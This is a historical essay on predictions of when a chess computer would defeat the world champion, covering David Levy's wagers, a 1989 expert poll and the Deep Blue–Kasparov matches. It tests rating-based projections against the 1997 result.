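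Chess players of the 1960s disagreed widely about whether a machine could become champion. Winter's *Chess and Computers* reproduces a 1963 account of three Soviet grandmasters discussing on Moscow television whether the champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh expected machines to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, thought a machine could not outplay a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human fantasy. David Bronstein expected separate championships for humans and machines. In a book published the same year, Horowitz and Rothenberg thought humans would keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Bobby Fischer wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, since it couldn't be as hard as reaching the moon. None of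 these predictions referred to a measured rate of progress.

### Levy's wagers

People had offered to bet on computer chess before Levy did. Winter quotes a January 1952 report about the CRC-102, a 500-pound portable computer that one of its designers claimed could play unbeatable chess. Donald Jacobs, the president of another computer company, offered to bet $1,000 on himself in a match of up to 20 games. The match never took place, supposedly because the machine was urgently needed for defence work.

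David Levy's bet began at a party in Edinburgh in 1968, during a workshop that the AI researcher Donald Michie ran each summer. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls beating John McCarthy in a casual game. McCarthy said that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy, who won the Scottish championship that year. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, more than half his annual salary of £895.

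Accounts differ on who first accepted Levy's bet. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, McCarthy took it after consulting Michie, who joined later. Levy remembers Michie asking for half of the bet on the spot. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ed Kozdrowicki, who had worked on a chess program called COKO, joined afterwards. In a letter published in February 1979, Levy named the same four men. The stakes below follow his oral history.

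| Opponent | Joined | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | 1968 | £250 |
| Donald Michie | 1968 | £250, raised to £500 in about 1974 |
| Seymour Papert | about 1969 | £250 |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | 1971 or later | £250 |

The bets totalled £1,250, all at even money, so each man presumably thought he was more likely than not to win. Papert was so confident that he proposed five years instead of ten, but Levy refused because he considered this unfair to Papert. Michie raised his stake when he was planning to work on chess programs himself, and made a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one that Michie had helped to develop.

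Neither side had much data. Levy had easily beaten a program by Alan Kotok a few weeks before the party, and thought McCarthy did not realise how much there was to chess. McCarthy relied on his confidence in artificial intelligence. But their forecast was far easier to test than Simon and Newell's, because the program only had to beat Levy. Levy put his own international rating in 1978 at 2360 to 2370, which is about 2465 on the US scale with the usual 100-point adjustment, or 2510 with the 150 points he preferred.

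Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* says Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when Chess 4.5 began to do well. That August, a year before he won the bet, he was already wary. "I'd need odds the next time," he said in Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977). Others were slower to notice the improvement. In 1976 Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and strong player, wrote that a current program could beat a master only through a freak blunder, perhaps by a drunken master playing 50 games at once.

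Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978, against Chess 4.7 running on a Control Data supercomputer. He checked for short tactical tricks and otherwise made slow moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program's search to reach. He took this approach too far in the first game and nearly lost, but drew it and won the next two. In the fourth he experimented with sharp tactical play and lost. He returned to his slow strategy, won the fifth game and took the match 3½–1½.

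The match settled the bet but measured the program's strength poorly. The score implies a difference of 147 rating points, with a standard error of about 170 because there were so few games. Levy thought the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was, and that he could have won 3½–½ by playing safely throughout, which would imply a difference of 338 points.

McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid Levy, but Kozdrowicki did not. McCarthy wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, whereas the actual progress had come from brute force. He had predicted both how soon programs would improve and how they would do it.

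Levy then bet $1,000 with Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming books, that he would stay unbeaten for another five years. An early-1980s report in the Star Tribune says Levy found no takers, but Levy's account names McCracken and dates the bet to 1979. The newspaper also reports that, according to Levy's business partner, Levy chose the shorter term because he thought his own company's programs would soon be able to beat him.

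At the end of the five years, Levy played Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, and won 4–0, though he thought one game might have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. He had trained with Danny Kopec, another international master, on what they called a "do-nothing" strategy of waiting for the machine to weaken its own position. He made no more bets after 1984 because he could see programs improving. Instead, he and *Omni* magazine offered $5,000 to the first team to beat him.

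Deep Thought's team won it in London in December 1989. Levy predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. He had retired from tournament chess in 1978 and was out of practice, but he thought the machine was stronger than he had ever been. The result was more one-sided than the ratings alone implied. If Levy had still been playing at 2510 on the US scale and Deep Thought at 2600, the machine would have had about a one-in-six chance of winning all four games, ignoring draws.

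The line through the ratings of MacHack VI and Belle passes Levy's 1978 strength in 1988 or 1989, depending on how his rating is converted. McCarthy and the others were therefore about ten years too early. Levy judged his own prospects well at every stage and committed himself for shorter periods as the programs improved.

### The 1989 poll

Around 1982, at a North American computer championship, Monroe Newborn predicted that a computer would be world champion within five years. The tournament director, Michael Valvo, said ten years, and Kathe and Dan Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, said 15. Thompson said more than 20, and some people said never. The most common prediction was around 2000. Two years later, a panel at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever become champion, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

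Levy and Newborn's 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess* includes a larger survey, which Phelps and Whitley summarise. The book lists the year in which each of 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton expected a chess program to be able "to defeat the human World Champion". The mean answer was 2005, and Whitley judged the median from the list to be 2000.

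The mean excluded anyone who answered "never", because that answer has no date to average, so the group looked more optimistic than it was. A few very late dates could make it look too pessimistic. Among 40 dated answers, changing one from 2000 to 2100 raises the mean by two and a half years. The median better reflects what a typical respondent expected.

The table shows the answers Whitley picked out from named people, and how fast machines would have had to improve for each to be right. The calculation uses US ratings of 2550 for Deep Thought and 2900 for Kasparov, a difference of 350 points.

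| Respondent | Year | Points a year needed from 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 70 |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | 58 |
| Robert Hyatt, and the median | 2000 | 32 |
| Mean of the dated answers | 2005 | 22 |
| David Levy | 2014 | 14 |
| David Cahlander | Never | – |

The best machines had been gaining just under 50 points a year, a rate that would have closed the gap in late 1996. Hsu expected faster progress, as did Kaufman, an international master who worked on chess programs. At least half the respondents apparently expected much slower progress, or thought a machine would need a clear rating lead before it could beat the champion.

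Whitley gives no reasons for the individual answers, but some of the respondents had published their views elsewhere. Hsu was designing the machine he hoped would win, so his answer of 1994 was partly a work schedule. A year later he and his colleagues gave 1992 as the earliest possible date. Levy's answer was 20 years later than the 1994 he had obtained by extending the trend in ratings, so he evidently did not trust that extrapolation. His chapter on how programs would beat Kasparov, in the book that Thompson prefaced, recommended giving programs much more chess knowledge. Marsland and Schaeffer called this idea powerful but very hard to carry out. If Levy believed that knowledge was the obstacle, he had reason to choose a late date.

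People in the field repeatedly predicted a slowdown. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) quotes Murray Campbell of the Deep Thought team on people who plotted ratings against time. They used to say that the curve would tail off at about 2200, then at 2400 once programs passed that level, and later at 2500. Belle's 1983 ratings gave them some support, since the gain per ply shrank in those games. But the ratings of successive machines had shown no slowdown by 1989. The popular estimate of the year 2000 had hardly changed since about 1982, although the best machine's rating had risen by some 350 points, half the gap between Belle and Kasparov.

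The 43 answers were also not fully independent, because everyone polled was at the same event and many would have known the same machines and heard the same arguments. The sample left out people with no interest in computer chess. *Deep Thought* (Leinecker, 1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, who was not in the sample, expected a computer champion within four years.

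### One game or a match

When Whitley put the question to an internet newsgroup in March 1993, readers noticed at once that it did not specify whether a program had to win a single game or a match. Don Wedding answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Roy Eassa gave 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin agreed with 1996 for a game but said "never" for a match, reasoning that no champion would agree to play one after losing a game to a machine that kept getting stronger.

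Hyatt, who had taken part in the poll, said that a match was implied. The respondents had been discussing when a computer would become world champion, if that were possible. Those words were left out of the question only because FIDE would not have sanctioned a title match. Whitley had also understood the question to mean a match.

A program could win a game against the champion years before it equalled him. If draws are ignored, a program rated 365 points below the champion has an even chance of winning at least one game out of six. At the historical rate of improvement, it would reach that level nearly eight years before it equalled the champion. Draws would shorten the interval, because a weaker player gets many of its points from them. Eassa's gap of ten years is close to this calculation, but Wedding's gap of 24 years implies that progress would slow sharply near the top.

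Steven Edwards, another reader, had a bet with clearer terms. In 1985 he wagered $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won when Hitech did so. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach champion level by the end of 1995, either by its rating or by beating the champion in a match. That deadline passed before Deep Blue first played Kasparov.

### Kasparov and Deep Thought

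Kasparov was the most prominent sceptic, and most forecasts were about him. Hsu and colleagues recount that in January 1988 a journalist in Paris asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen ten months later. The grandmaster Raymond Keene admitted in *Henceforward* (Keene, 1988) that he had "never truly believed" computers would defeat grandmasters.

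In a 1989 interview that Winter translates from the French, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that intelligence includes intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could see a machine writing a novel or poetry. His argument was about what chess requires rather than about speed or ratings, so a machine's rising rating could not count against it until that rating reached his own.

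Garry Kasparov won both games of an exhibition against Deep Thought in New York on 22 October 1989 (Chessprogramming wiki, *Kasparov versus Deep Thought 1989*). In The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989), he said that he had played quietly with Black in the first game and tried to crush the machine in the opening of the second. He also predicted that machines would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years, although less than two years earlier he had ruled out a computer beating any grandmaster before 2000.

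Hsu expected the existing machine, Deep Thought, to lose its February 1990 game against Anatoly Karpov. He predicted that he would resign on its behalf between moves 40 and 60. Müller and Schaeffer reprint his report of the game, which lasted until move 65. Deep Thought had held a drawn position for much of the endgame before making a mistake.

Kasparov also argued privately to the Deep Thought team that the very best players could prepare to exploit the special weaknesses of machines, a testable claim that the team reported in its 1990 *Scientific American* article. Levy had won two bets that way. Bronstein soon provided stronger evidence. After losing to Hitech at the 1990 Aegon tournament, he studied how to play computers and, at nearly 70, scored 11½ points out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 events combined. However, his opponents were mostly commercial programs, much slower than the machine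 IBM was planning.

Results at faster time limits also encouraged the sceptics. In the first Harvard Cup, in 1989, four US grandmasters beat Deep Thought, Hitech, ChipTest and Mephisto by 13½–2½, with 25 minutes a side. By the Elo formula, the machines performed about 290 points below the grandmasters. In 1995 the human team beat a field of mostly microcomputer programs by 23½–12½, a gap of about 110 points. The players changed from year to year, so the comparison is rough, but the sceptics' best evidence was getting weaker.

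### Hyatt's passed pawn

In February 1993 Larsen beat a 14-processor prototype of Deep Blue in Copenhagen, 2½–1½. He called it nonsense to think the team could build a machine to beat Kasparov in 1994, and suggested "maybe in twenty more years". Answering Whitley's question the following week, Hyatt said he now suspected 2010 to 2020, although in 1989 he had said 2000.

Hyatt's reason came from a couple of years of trying to teach Cray Blitz to judge an isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn wins some games and is lost in others, depending on how much effort each side must spend to attack or defend it. A program would have to search much too deep to see the pawn created, both sides' pieces rearranged around it and the result. Hyatt could usually tell the good cases from the bad but could not turn that judgement into a rule.

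Two weeks earlier, Cray Blitz had created such a pawn from a solid position against another program. Its evaluation rose, but its pieces then became tied to defending the pawn, and Cray Blitz was lucky to draw. Hyatt had seen a similar error in a program that gave a large bonus for a rook on the seventh rank. The program kept its rook there with no pawns to attack, even though the rook was needed elsewhere.

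He thought general rules of this kind would get programs past masters and perhaps international masters, but not past Kasparov or Karpov if those two could survive the tactics, which he believed they could. He conceded that a 14-ply Deep Blue might make the tactics "nearly overwhelming", but he doubted that the team would reach that planned depth. His forecast depended on that doubt and on his judgement that better evaluation would take decades.

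The passed pawn was a real weakness, but it did not imply any particular date, because Hyatt did not estimate how quickly programmers were fixing such problems or how many rating points programs lost to them. Two days later, in the same discussion, he put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 points above the best machines. The machines would have taken until 2010 or 2020 to close that gap only if their progress had slowed to between 7 and 18 points a year. At the historical rate of about 47 points a year, the gap would have closed between 1997 and 1999.

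## The 1996 and 1997 matches as a test of the projections

Kasparov and Deep Blue played six games in Philadelphia in February 1996 and six in New York in May 1997, all at standard tournament time limits. Deep Blue won the opening game in Philadelphia, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under those limits. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. In New York he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

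### Two versions of Deep Blue

The machine that played in Philadelphia was barely finished. According to Chabris's *The Last Human Champion?*, the first chips reached the team in September 1995, but they had a serious bug, so the team had to order a second version. The team could not use its full supercomputer until about two weeks before the match, and the program still failed about once every four hours. With about 200 chips, the machine examined 100 million positions a second, twice what the team had forecast three months earlier. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked on its openings and chess knowledge for only two months.

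The score was level after four games. By then, Hsu writes, Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily. Hsu had argued in 1990 that speed alone was enough, but he concluded that it apparently wasn't.

For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over further programming that could have made the system two to four times as fast. Hsu revised the chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible and made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software, so that the team could correct a weakness between games. The team changed some weights during the New York match.

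Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that Benjamin worked on the project full time from August 1996 and that several other grandmasters, including Miguel Illescas of Spain, tested the machine. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a world-class backgammon program, helped tune the evaluation function with neural networks. The team had prepared the openings thoroughly, and Deep Blue's second move in the first game surprised Kasparov.

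In the 1997 machine, 30 processors of an IBM supercomputer controlled 480 chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions. All 30 processors searched the next four plies, and the chips searched the last four and followed captures beyond them. The ordinary search reached about 12 plies, and extensions took forcing lines to about 40.

The table compares the two machines with the plans of 1990 and 1995. The 1995 plan is from *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995).

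| | 1990 plan | 1995 plan | 1996 machine | 1997 machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 1,024 | about 200 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | at least 3 million | 3–5 million | – | 2–2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole system | about 1 billion | about 1 billion | about 100 million | 200 million |
| Ordinary search depth in plies | 14–15 | – | – | about 12 |

The 1997 machine had a sustained speed of 200 million positions a second, which is the figure to use in the projections. The billion positions a second sometimes credited to it was its theoretical peak, with every chip busy all the time.

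### Performance ratings from six games

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6 in New York, or 58.3 percent, so the rating difference is

400 × log10(3.5 / 2.5) = 58 points

Wikipedia's *1997 in chess* gives Kasparov's rating in January 1997 as 2795, which makes Deep Blue's performance rating 2853. Schaeffer and Plaat put Kasparov at 2820 by the time of the match, which would raise the performance rating to 2878. The calculations below use 2795.

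Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 in Philadelphia, which puts it 120 rating points below Kasparov. If Kasparov's rating is again taken as 2795, Deep Blue's performance rating was 2675.

Six games leave a wide margin of error. The table gives 95 percent ranges based on the wins, draws and losses in each match. The method is crude for so few games, and it treats each game as independent.

| Match | Deep Blue's score | Difference from Kasparov | Standard error | 95% range of performance rating |
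|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2 / 6 | −120 | 119 | 2220 to 2890 |
| 1997 | 3½ / 6 | +58 | 100 | 2655 to 3110 |

Deep Blue's improvement of 179 points between the matches has a standard error of about 155, so chance could account for all of it. Its speed had doubled, which was worth between 40 and 100 points according to the various estimates. The rest could have come from the new chess knowledge, better openings, weaker play by Kasparov or luck, and it is impossible to tell from the games how much each contributed.

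A single decision could move either rating by about 60 points. In the fifth game in Philadelphia, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured him, but its team declined because they wanted to learn more about how it played, and Deep Blue lost. A draw would have left it 58 points below Kasparov in that match instead of 120.

A performance rating is also weaker evidence of strength than a rating earned over years. The Spectator (1994) warned that a result from one event could be a "one-off peak", and listed Karpov's performance of 2977 at Linares that year. That was more than 120 points above Deep Blue's performance in New York, but Karpov's published rating in January 1997 was 2760.

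### The projections at 200 million positions a second

Deep Thought had played at about 2600 on the US scale while searching 750,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was 267 times as fast, a difference of 8.1 doublings. Its projected rating is about 3225 at the team's rate of 200 points for each sixfold increase in speed, or 77 per doubling, and about 2920 at 40 points per doubling.

Both figures must be lowered by the usual 100 points before they can be compared with Kasparov's international rating. The table makes this adjustment and gives the score each projection implies against a player rated 2795. It includes the other starting points and gains discussed earlier, and uses Deep Blue's actual speed instead of the planned one. In the rows that count in plies, each additional ply takes 5.5 times the work.

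| Starting point (US scale) | Assumed gain | US rating | International rating | Expected points out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 2600 | 100 per doubling (Newborn) | 3405 | 3305 | 5.7 |
| Deep Thought, 2600 | 200 per sixfold speed-up (its designers) | 3225 | 3125 | 5.2 |
| Deep Thought, 2600 | 40 per doubling | 2920 | 2820 | 3.2 |
| Deep Thought, 2600 | 98 for the first ply, then 23% less for each | 2845 | 2745 | 2.6 |
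| Deep Thought, 2500 | 40 per doubling (Caltech) | 2845 | 2745 | 2.6 |
| Belle, 2300 | 246 per ply | 3330 | 3230 | 5.5 |
| Belle, 2300 | 120 per ply | 2800 | 2700 | 2.2 |
| **Actual result, 1997** | – | 2955 | 2855 | 3.5 |

All the projections that assume a reduced gain come within 155 points of the result, and all those that use the gains measured at lower strength are at least 270 points too high. A machine rated 3125 would have a 1 to 3 percent chance of scoring 3½ points or fewer in six games against a player rated 2795, depending on how many games were drawn. Six games are enough to cast serious doubt on the team's rule, but not to distinguish between the lower projections.

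Without the rating conversion, the projection at 40 points per doubling would imply a score of 4 out of 6 instead of 3.2, and the Caltech projection would match the result to within about ten rating points.

A rise from 2500 to 2853 on the international scale over 8.1 doublings of speed works out to 44 points per doubling, or 113 per sixfold speed-up. Across the 95 percent range for the match rating, the gain per doubling runs from 19 to 75 points. The conversion between scales adds more uncertainty. The gain was 38 points per doubling if the correct adjustment was 50 points, and 62 if it was 250, the largest in use.

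Deep Thought 2, which IBM's team completed in 1991 as an interim step, provides a check that doesn't require converting ratings, because its designers put it close to 2600 on the international scale. It searched 3 to 5 million positions a second. If its speed is taken as 4 million, Deep Blue was 50 times as fast and gained 45 points per doubling of speed. Both estimates include the effect of six or seven years of better software, so speed alone probably added less.

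The projection from the 1970s is harder to test because its starting speed is uncertain. In *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a newspaper column from February 1989, Rocks gives about 4,000 positions a second for the top programs of the late 1970s. Deep Blue was 50,000 times as fast, enough to search 5.2 plies deeper if each ply takes eight times the work. Starting from a rating of 1800, Simon and Schaeffer's 250 points per ply would give about 3100. Using their lower figure of 100 points per ply above 2200 would give about 2560. The match rating is roughly midway between the two.

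Before the New York match, John Stanback projected Deep Blue's rating in the newsgroup thread that Uski began in 1996, assuming that each doubling of speed would add less than the last. He started with a typical program rated 2200 at 1,000 positions a second, added 70 points for the first doubling, and cut the gain by about a tenth each time. Under that rule, no amount of speed could raise the program's rating past 2900. He also assumed that parallel search wasted much of Deep Blue's power, so that its 250 million positions a second were worth only 64 million on a single processor. This gave Deep Blue a rating of 2763, which implies a score of 2.7 out of 6 against Kasparov.

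### Two ways to rescue the 200-point rule

The team had revised its forecast by 1995. Hsu and colleagues then rated Kasparov 350 points above Deep Thought and added 200 points because he had studied the machine's games before their 1989 exhibition match. At 200 points per ply, they estimated that closing the 550-point gap would take three more plies of search. This required a machine 216 times as fast as Deep Thought, searching about 150 million positions a second.

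This forecast fits both matches fairly well. At Deep Blue's 1997 speed of 200 million positions a second, it puts the machine about 80 rating points above Kasparov, for an expected score of 3.7 out of 6. At the 1996 speed of 100 million, it predicts an even match, and Deep Blue's actual score of 2 is within the margin of error.

But the 200 points for preparation were a guess, and they offset most of the difference between the team's gain and a lower one. They are also hard to justify for 1997, when Kasparov had no games by the new machine to study. Without them, the rule rates Deep Blue about 280 points above Kasparov and predicts a score of 5 out of 6.

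The team acknowledged that Belle's gains had tapered off beyond eight plies, but kept its rule because, it wrote, the effect "did not actually happen" when faster machines appeared. Deep Thought and, to a lesser degree, Hitech had played well above what Belle's curve predicted for their speed. The team suggested that Belle might not have suited higher speeds, or that deep searchers needed different chess knowledge. Under either explanation, some of the later machines' strength came from better design, so their ratings do not show that the gain from speed alone stayed constant.

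The other possibility is that an extra ply was still worth 200 points but extra speed added fewer plies than expected. Deep Thought's calculated search depth was 10 or 11 plies, and a 267-fold speed-up should have added about three more, but Deep Blue reached about 12. A gain of one or two plies at 200 points each gives an international rating of 2700 to 2900, which matches the result.

That explanation is plausible, since Deep Blue devoted much of its search to extensions and included some checks in the search that followed captures. The explanation also weakens the forecast, because the team had to convert speed into plies before it could use the rule. The comparison is also inexact, because Deep Thought's depth is inferred from the depth planned for its successor.

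Thompson's estimate of depth was more accurate. He had estimated that world-class play would require searching 12 or 13 plies, and Deep Blue narrowly won the 1997 match while searching about 12. Extrapolating from Belle's eight plies at 160,000 positions a second gives 12.2 plies at Deep Blue's speed, so each additional ply increased the work by close to the factor that programmers had measured in the 1980s.

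### Errors of gain, speed and schedule

In 1990 Hsu and colleagues projected a US rating of about 3400. Deep Blue's result in New York was about 2955 on that scale, 450 points lower. The machine ran at 200 million positions a second instead of a billion, which accounts for 180 points of the difference by the team's rule. If the starting rating was right, the other 270 points are error in the projected gain.

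Deep Blue was slower than the 1995 plan projected for three reasons. It had fewer than half the planned number of chips, each chip was about half as fast as planned, and the system sustained just under a fifth of the chips' combined speed instead of the assumed 30 percent.

The schedule slipped about four years, from 1992 to 1996. Chabris writes that the early plan was too ambitious for three people. Hsu spent more than three years designing the new chip, largely by himself. It had over a million transistors, compared with about 36,000 in his first chip, and the evaluation function filled two-thirds of it.

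The date of the victory depended mainly on the schedule. The team projected a 500-point lead over Kasparov, so it could overestimate both the machine's speed and the rating gain from each doubling of speed and still build a machine of about his strength. Even at 40 points per doubling, a machine searching the planned billion positions a second would have been rated over 100 points above him. A machine finished in 1992 would have lacked the chess knowledge added later, and the 1996 defeat suggests it would have needed that knowledge.

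The Caltech forecast had nearly the opposite error. Its assumed gain of 40 points per doubling of speed was close to the 44 implied by the match, but its projected speed of 3.75 billion positions a second by 1995 was too high. Deep Blue reached about a nineteenth of that speed in 1997. Because the assumed gain was small, correcting for the shortfall lowers the forecast by only 170 points.

By 1995 the team was making a bolder claim, that a properly optimised system with just eight of the new chips could "conceivably" equal an unprepared Kasparov. Each chip was about as fast as the whole of Deep Thought 2, which was some 200 rating points weaker than Kasparov, and an eightfold speed-up at 200 rating points per ply would add 232. The machine that played in Philadelphia had about 25 times as many chips and lost the match by two points. It was far from properly optimised, so the result did not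 quite refute the claim, but it made the arithmetic behind it look doubtful.

Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the 3400 projection and the Hitech team's conclusion that depth without more knowledge would not produce a champion in the foreseeable future. He also notes that Moravec's 1998 chart rises in a nearly straight line up to Deep Thought 2 but shows Deep Blue well below that line, at 2700 to 2750. The 1997 match in New York did not test the Hitech team's conclusion, because Deep Blue had gained both depth and knowledge. The 1996 loss in Philadelphia fits the conclusion somewhat better, because the chess advisers had given that machine little new knowledge.

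### How much the New York result proves

Deep Blue could have won in New York without being the stronger player. If half of all games are drawn, a machine equal to Kasparov would win 39 percent of six-game matches, and one rated 100 points below him would win about 9 percent. The victory makes it unlikely that Deep Blue was much weaker than Kasparov, but it does not show which was stronger.

The second game of the 1997 match is the best reason to doubt the score. Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov but then made an error that let him force a draw by perpetual check. Kasparov resigned without seeing the draw. The drawing line was also slightly too long for Deep Blue's search to find, but chess players on the internet found it soon afterwards. If the game had been drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3, and Deep Blue's performance rating would have fallen to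 Kasparov's own 2795.

However, Deep Blue had also missed a draw in the first game. Analysis after the game found that it could have saved the position once the queens were exchanged. Correcting both errors leaves the score at 3½–2½. Schaeffer and Plaat also report that Kasparov missed at least one win in the fourth game, and they thought he had played better chess over the match but failed to convert his chances. Ratings are calculated from results, so such failures count against a player however well he played before them.

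The second game may also have affected the remaining games. Kasparov wrote that it left a scar in his memory and kept him from his usual concentration. If so, the six games were not independent, and the standard error, which is calculated as if they were, understates the uncertainty. In the last game he played a known opening blunder on his seventh move, probably because he reversed the order of two prepared moves, and resigned after 19 moves.

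Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened in the second game, because he did not believe a computer could have found one quiet bishop move. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue's first choice won material but allowed Kasparov compensation, and when its value dropped during the search, the machine spent about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, finding a better move. Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that the match's appeals committee and almost all independent observers rejected the allegation.

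His complaint about preparation was stronger. Before the Philadelphia match, Kasparov had asked for the machine's training games and for test games of his own, and IBM refused both. IBM also kept its preparations for New York secret, although a smaller version of the machine, Deep Blue Junior, played public exhibitions. The team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while he had only the 1996 match and commercial programs to learn from. He said he prepared the conventional strategy against computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early confrontation and wait for positional mistakes. The strategy worked only in the first game.

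The team estimated in 1995 that studying a machine's games was worth 200 points to Kasparov. If that estimate was right, a Deep Blue he had studied would have performed about 140 points below him in New York instead of 58 above, with an expected score of 1.8 points out of 6.

The effect may have been smaller. Kasparov had no access to the machine's games before Philadelphia either, yet he learned enough during that match to win it. In New York he had five games to learn from before the last one, though the team could adjust the machine between games. He also chose openings he rarely played, which was partly his own mistake. Schaeffer and Plaat add that he refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs.

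In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, Levy (1997) compared earlier predictions with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and one from the yearly rise in playing strength. He used the results as guidelines for judging whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. He concluded that it clearly belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand.

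Kramnik and Ivanchuk shared fourth place on the January 1997 list at 2740, so Levy's claim is true only if Deep Blue's strength was above that. Its performance rating in the New York match was 113 points higher, a little more than one standard error. If that match is the only evidence, the probability that Deep Blue was stronger than 2740 is about 87 percent. Including the Philadelphia match would lower the probability, but the machine that played there was weaker.

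Schaeffer and Plaat were less willing to rank Deep Blue, because it had proved itself against only one top player. They thought Karpov's positional style might give it trouble, and pointed out that IBM had paid for the match, whereas a human challenger would have had to qualify. Chabris called Deep Blue one of the greatest players of all time. He and Kasparov both wanted it to enter open competition. Kasparov also proposed a ten-game rematch, with advance access to the logs of ten Deep Blue games. Levy expected another match only if the world title was at stake.

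Comparison with later programs raises some doubt about Deep Blue's absolute strength. In an excerpt published by Chess Tigers, a grandmaster preparing for a match against the program Deep Fritz, planned for 2001, recalls that he analysed all the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop and that, to his "extreme surprise", Fritz played better than Deep Blue. This is one player's impression, but it is consistent with the estimates that the best commercial software had been hundreds of rating points stronger than academic software at equal speed.

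### The forecast dates

Most forecasters had predicted the year when a machine would be able to beat the champion in a match or would reach champion strength. The table compares those years with 1997. "Early" means the forecast year was before 1997, and "late" means it was after.

| Made | Forecaster | Method | Year given | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Judgement | 1967 | 30 early |
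| 1981 | Thompson, as reported | Judgement | 2006–2011 | 9–14 late |
| 1981 | mclure | Judgement | 2006–2021 | 9–24 late |
| About 1982 | Newborn | Judgement | 1987 | 10 early |
| About 1982 | Valvo | Judgement | 1992 | 5 early |
| About 1982 | Kathe and Dan Spracklen | Judgement | 1997 | 0 |
| About 1982 | Thompson | Judgement | After 2002 | More than 5 late |
| 1986 | Levy | Ratings against year | 1994 | 3 early |
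| 1988 | Berliner | Ratings against year | 1998 | 1 late |
| 1989 | Berliner, as reported | Successor to Deep Thought | 1992 | 5 early |
| 1989 | Hsu | Poll | 1994 | 3 early |
| 1989 | Kaufman | Poll | 1995 | 2 early |
| 1989 | Hyatt, and the median | Poll | 2000 | 3 late |
| 1989 | Mean of dated answers | Poll | 2005 | 8 late |
| 1989 | Levy | Poll | 2014 | 17 late |
| About 1990 | Edwards | Wager | 1995 | 2 early |
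| 1990 | Deep Thought's designers | Planned hardware | 1992 | 5 early |
| 1990 | Adams | Judgement | 1994 | 3 early |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Judgement | 1998 | 1 late |
| By 1995 | Caltech | Planned hardware | 1995 | 2 early |
| 1993 | Phelps | Judgement | 1994 | 3 early |
| 1993 | Hsieh | Judgement | 1996 | 1 early |
| 1993 | Eassa | Judgement | 2003 | 6 late |
| 1993 | Thorat | Judgement | 2008 | 11 late |
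| 1993 | Larsen | Judgement | About 2013 | 16 late |
| 1993 | Hyatt | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 late |
| 1993 | Wedding | Judgement | 2020 | 23 late |

Rocks attributes the three-year forecast of 1989 to Berliner as head of the Deep Thought project, but the students who built Deep Thought had no faculty supervisor from computer chess. The forecast also contradicts the date of 1998 that Berliner gave the year before, so Rocks may have confused Berliner's team with Deep Thought's. Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, gave his date as a deadline, according to AGIRecord's *kurzweil-1990*, and the event happened in time. Berliner also wrote "by 1998", so both forecasts were right as worded.

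The dates projected by the two lines of ratings against year were off by three years and one year. The same method also gave a good estimate of playing strength. The line through MacHack VI and Belle reaches about 2880 on the US scale in May 1997, or 2780 on the international scale. That rating implies a score of 2.9 out of 6 against Kasparov. Most experts questioned shortly before the New York match expected Deep Blue to score 2 points or fewer. Forecasts for the 1996 match in Philadelphia had ranged from a 4–2 win for Deep Blue to a 6–0 win for Kasparov.

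Two forecasts of a date are a small sample, and their success depended on a team spending years on special-purpose hardware. Still, the date from Levy's graph was 14 years closer to the actual result than 2014, the year he gave in the poll.

Guesses made without extrapolation were sometimes just as accurate, but nobody could have known in advance whose guess to trust. With so many guesses spread over half a century, a few were bound to fall near 1997. Hsieh, writing in the same newsgroup thread as Phelps and Whitley, was only a year early, but he was willing to bet that the winner would not be Deep Blue. He expected a commercial program on better hardware to win.

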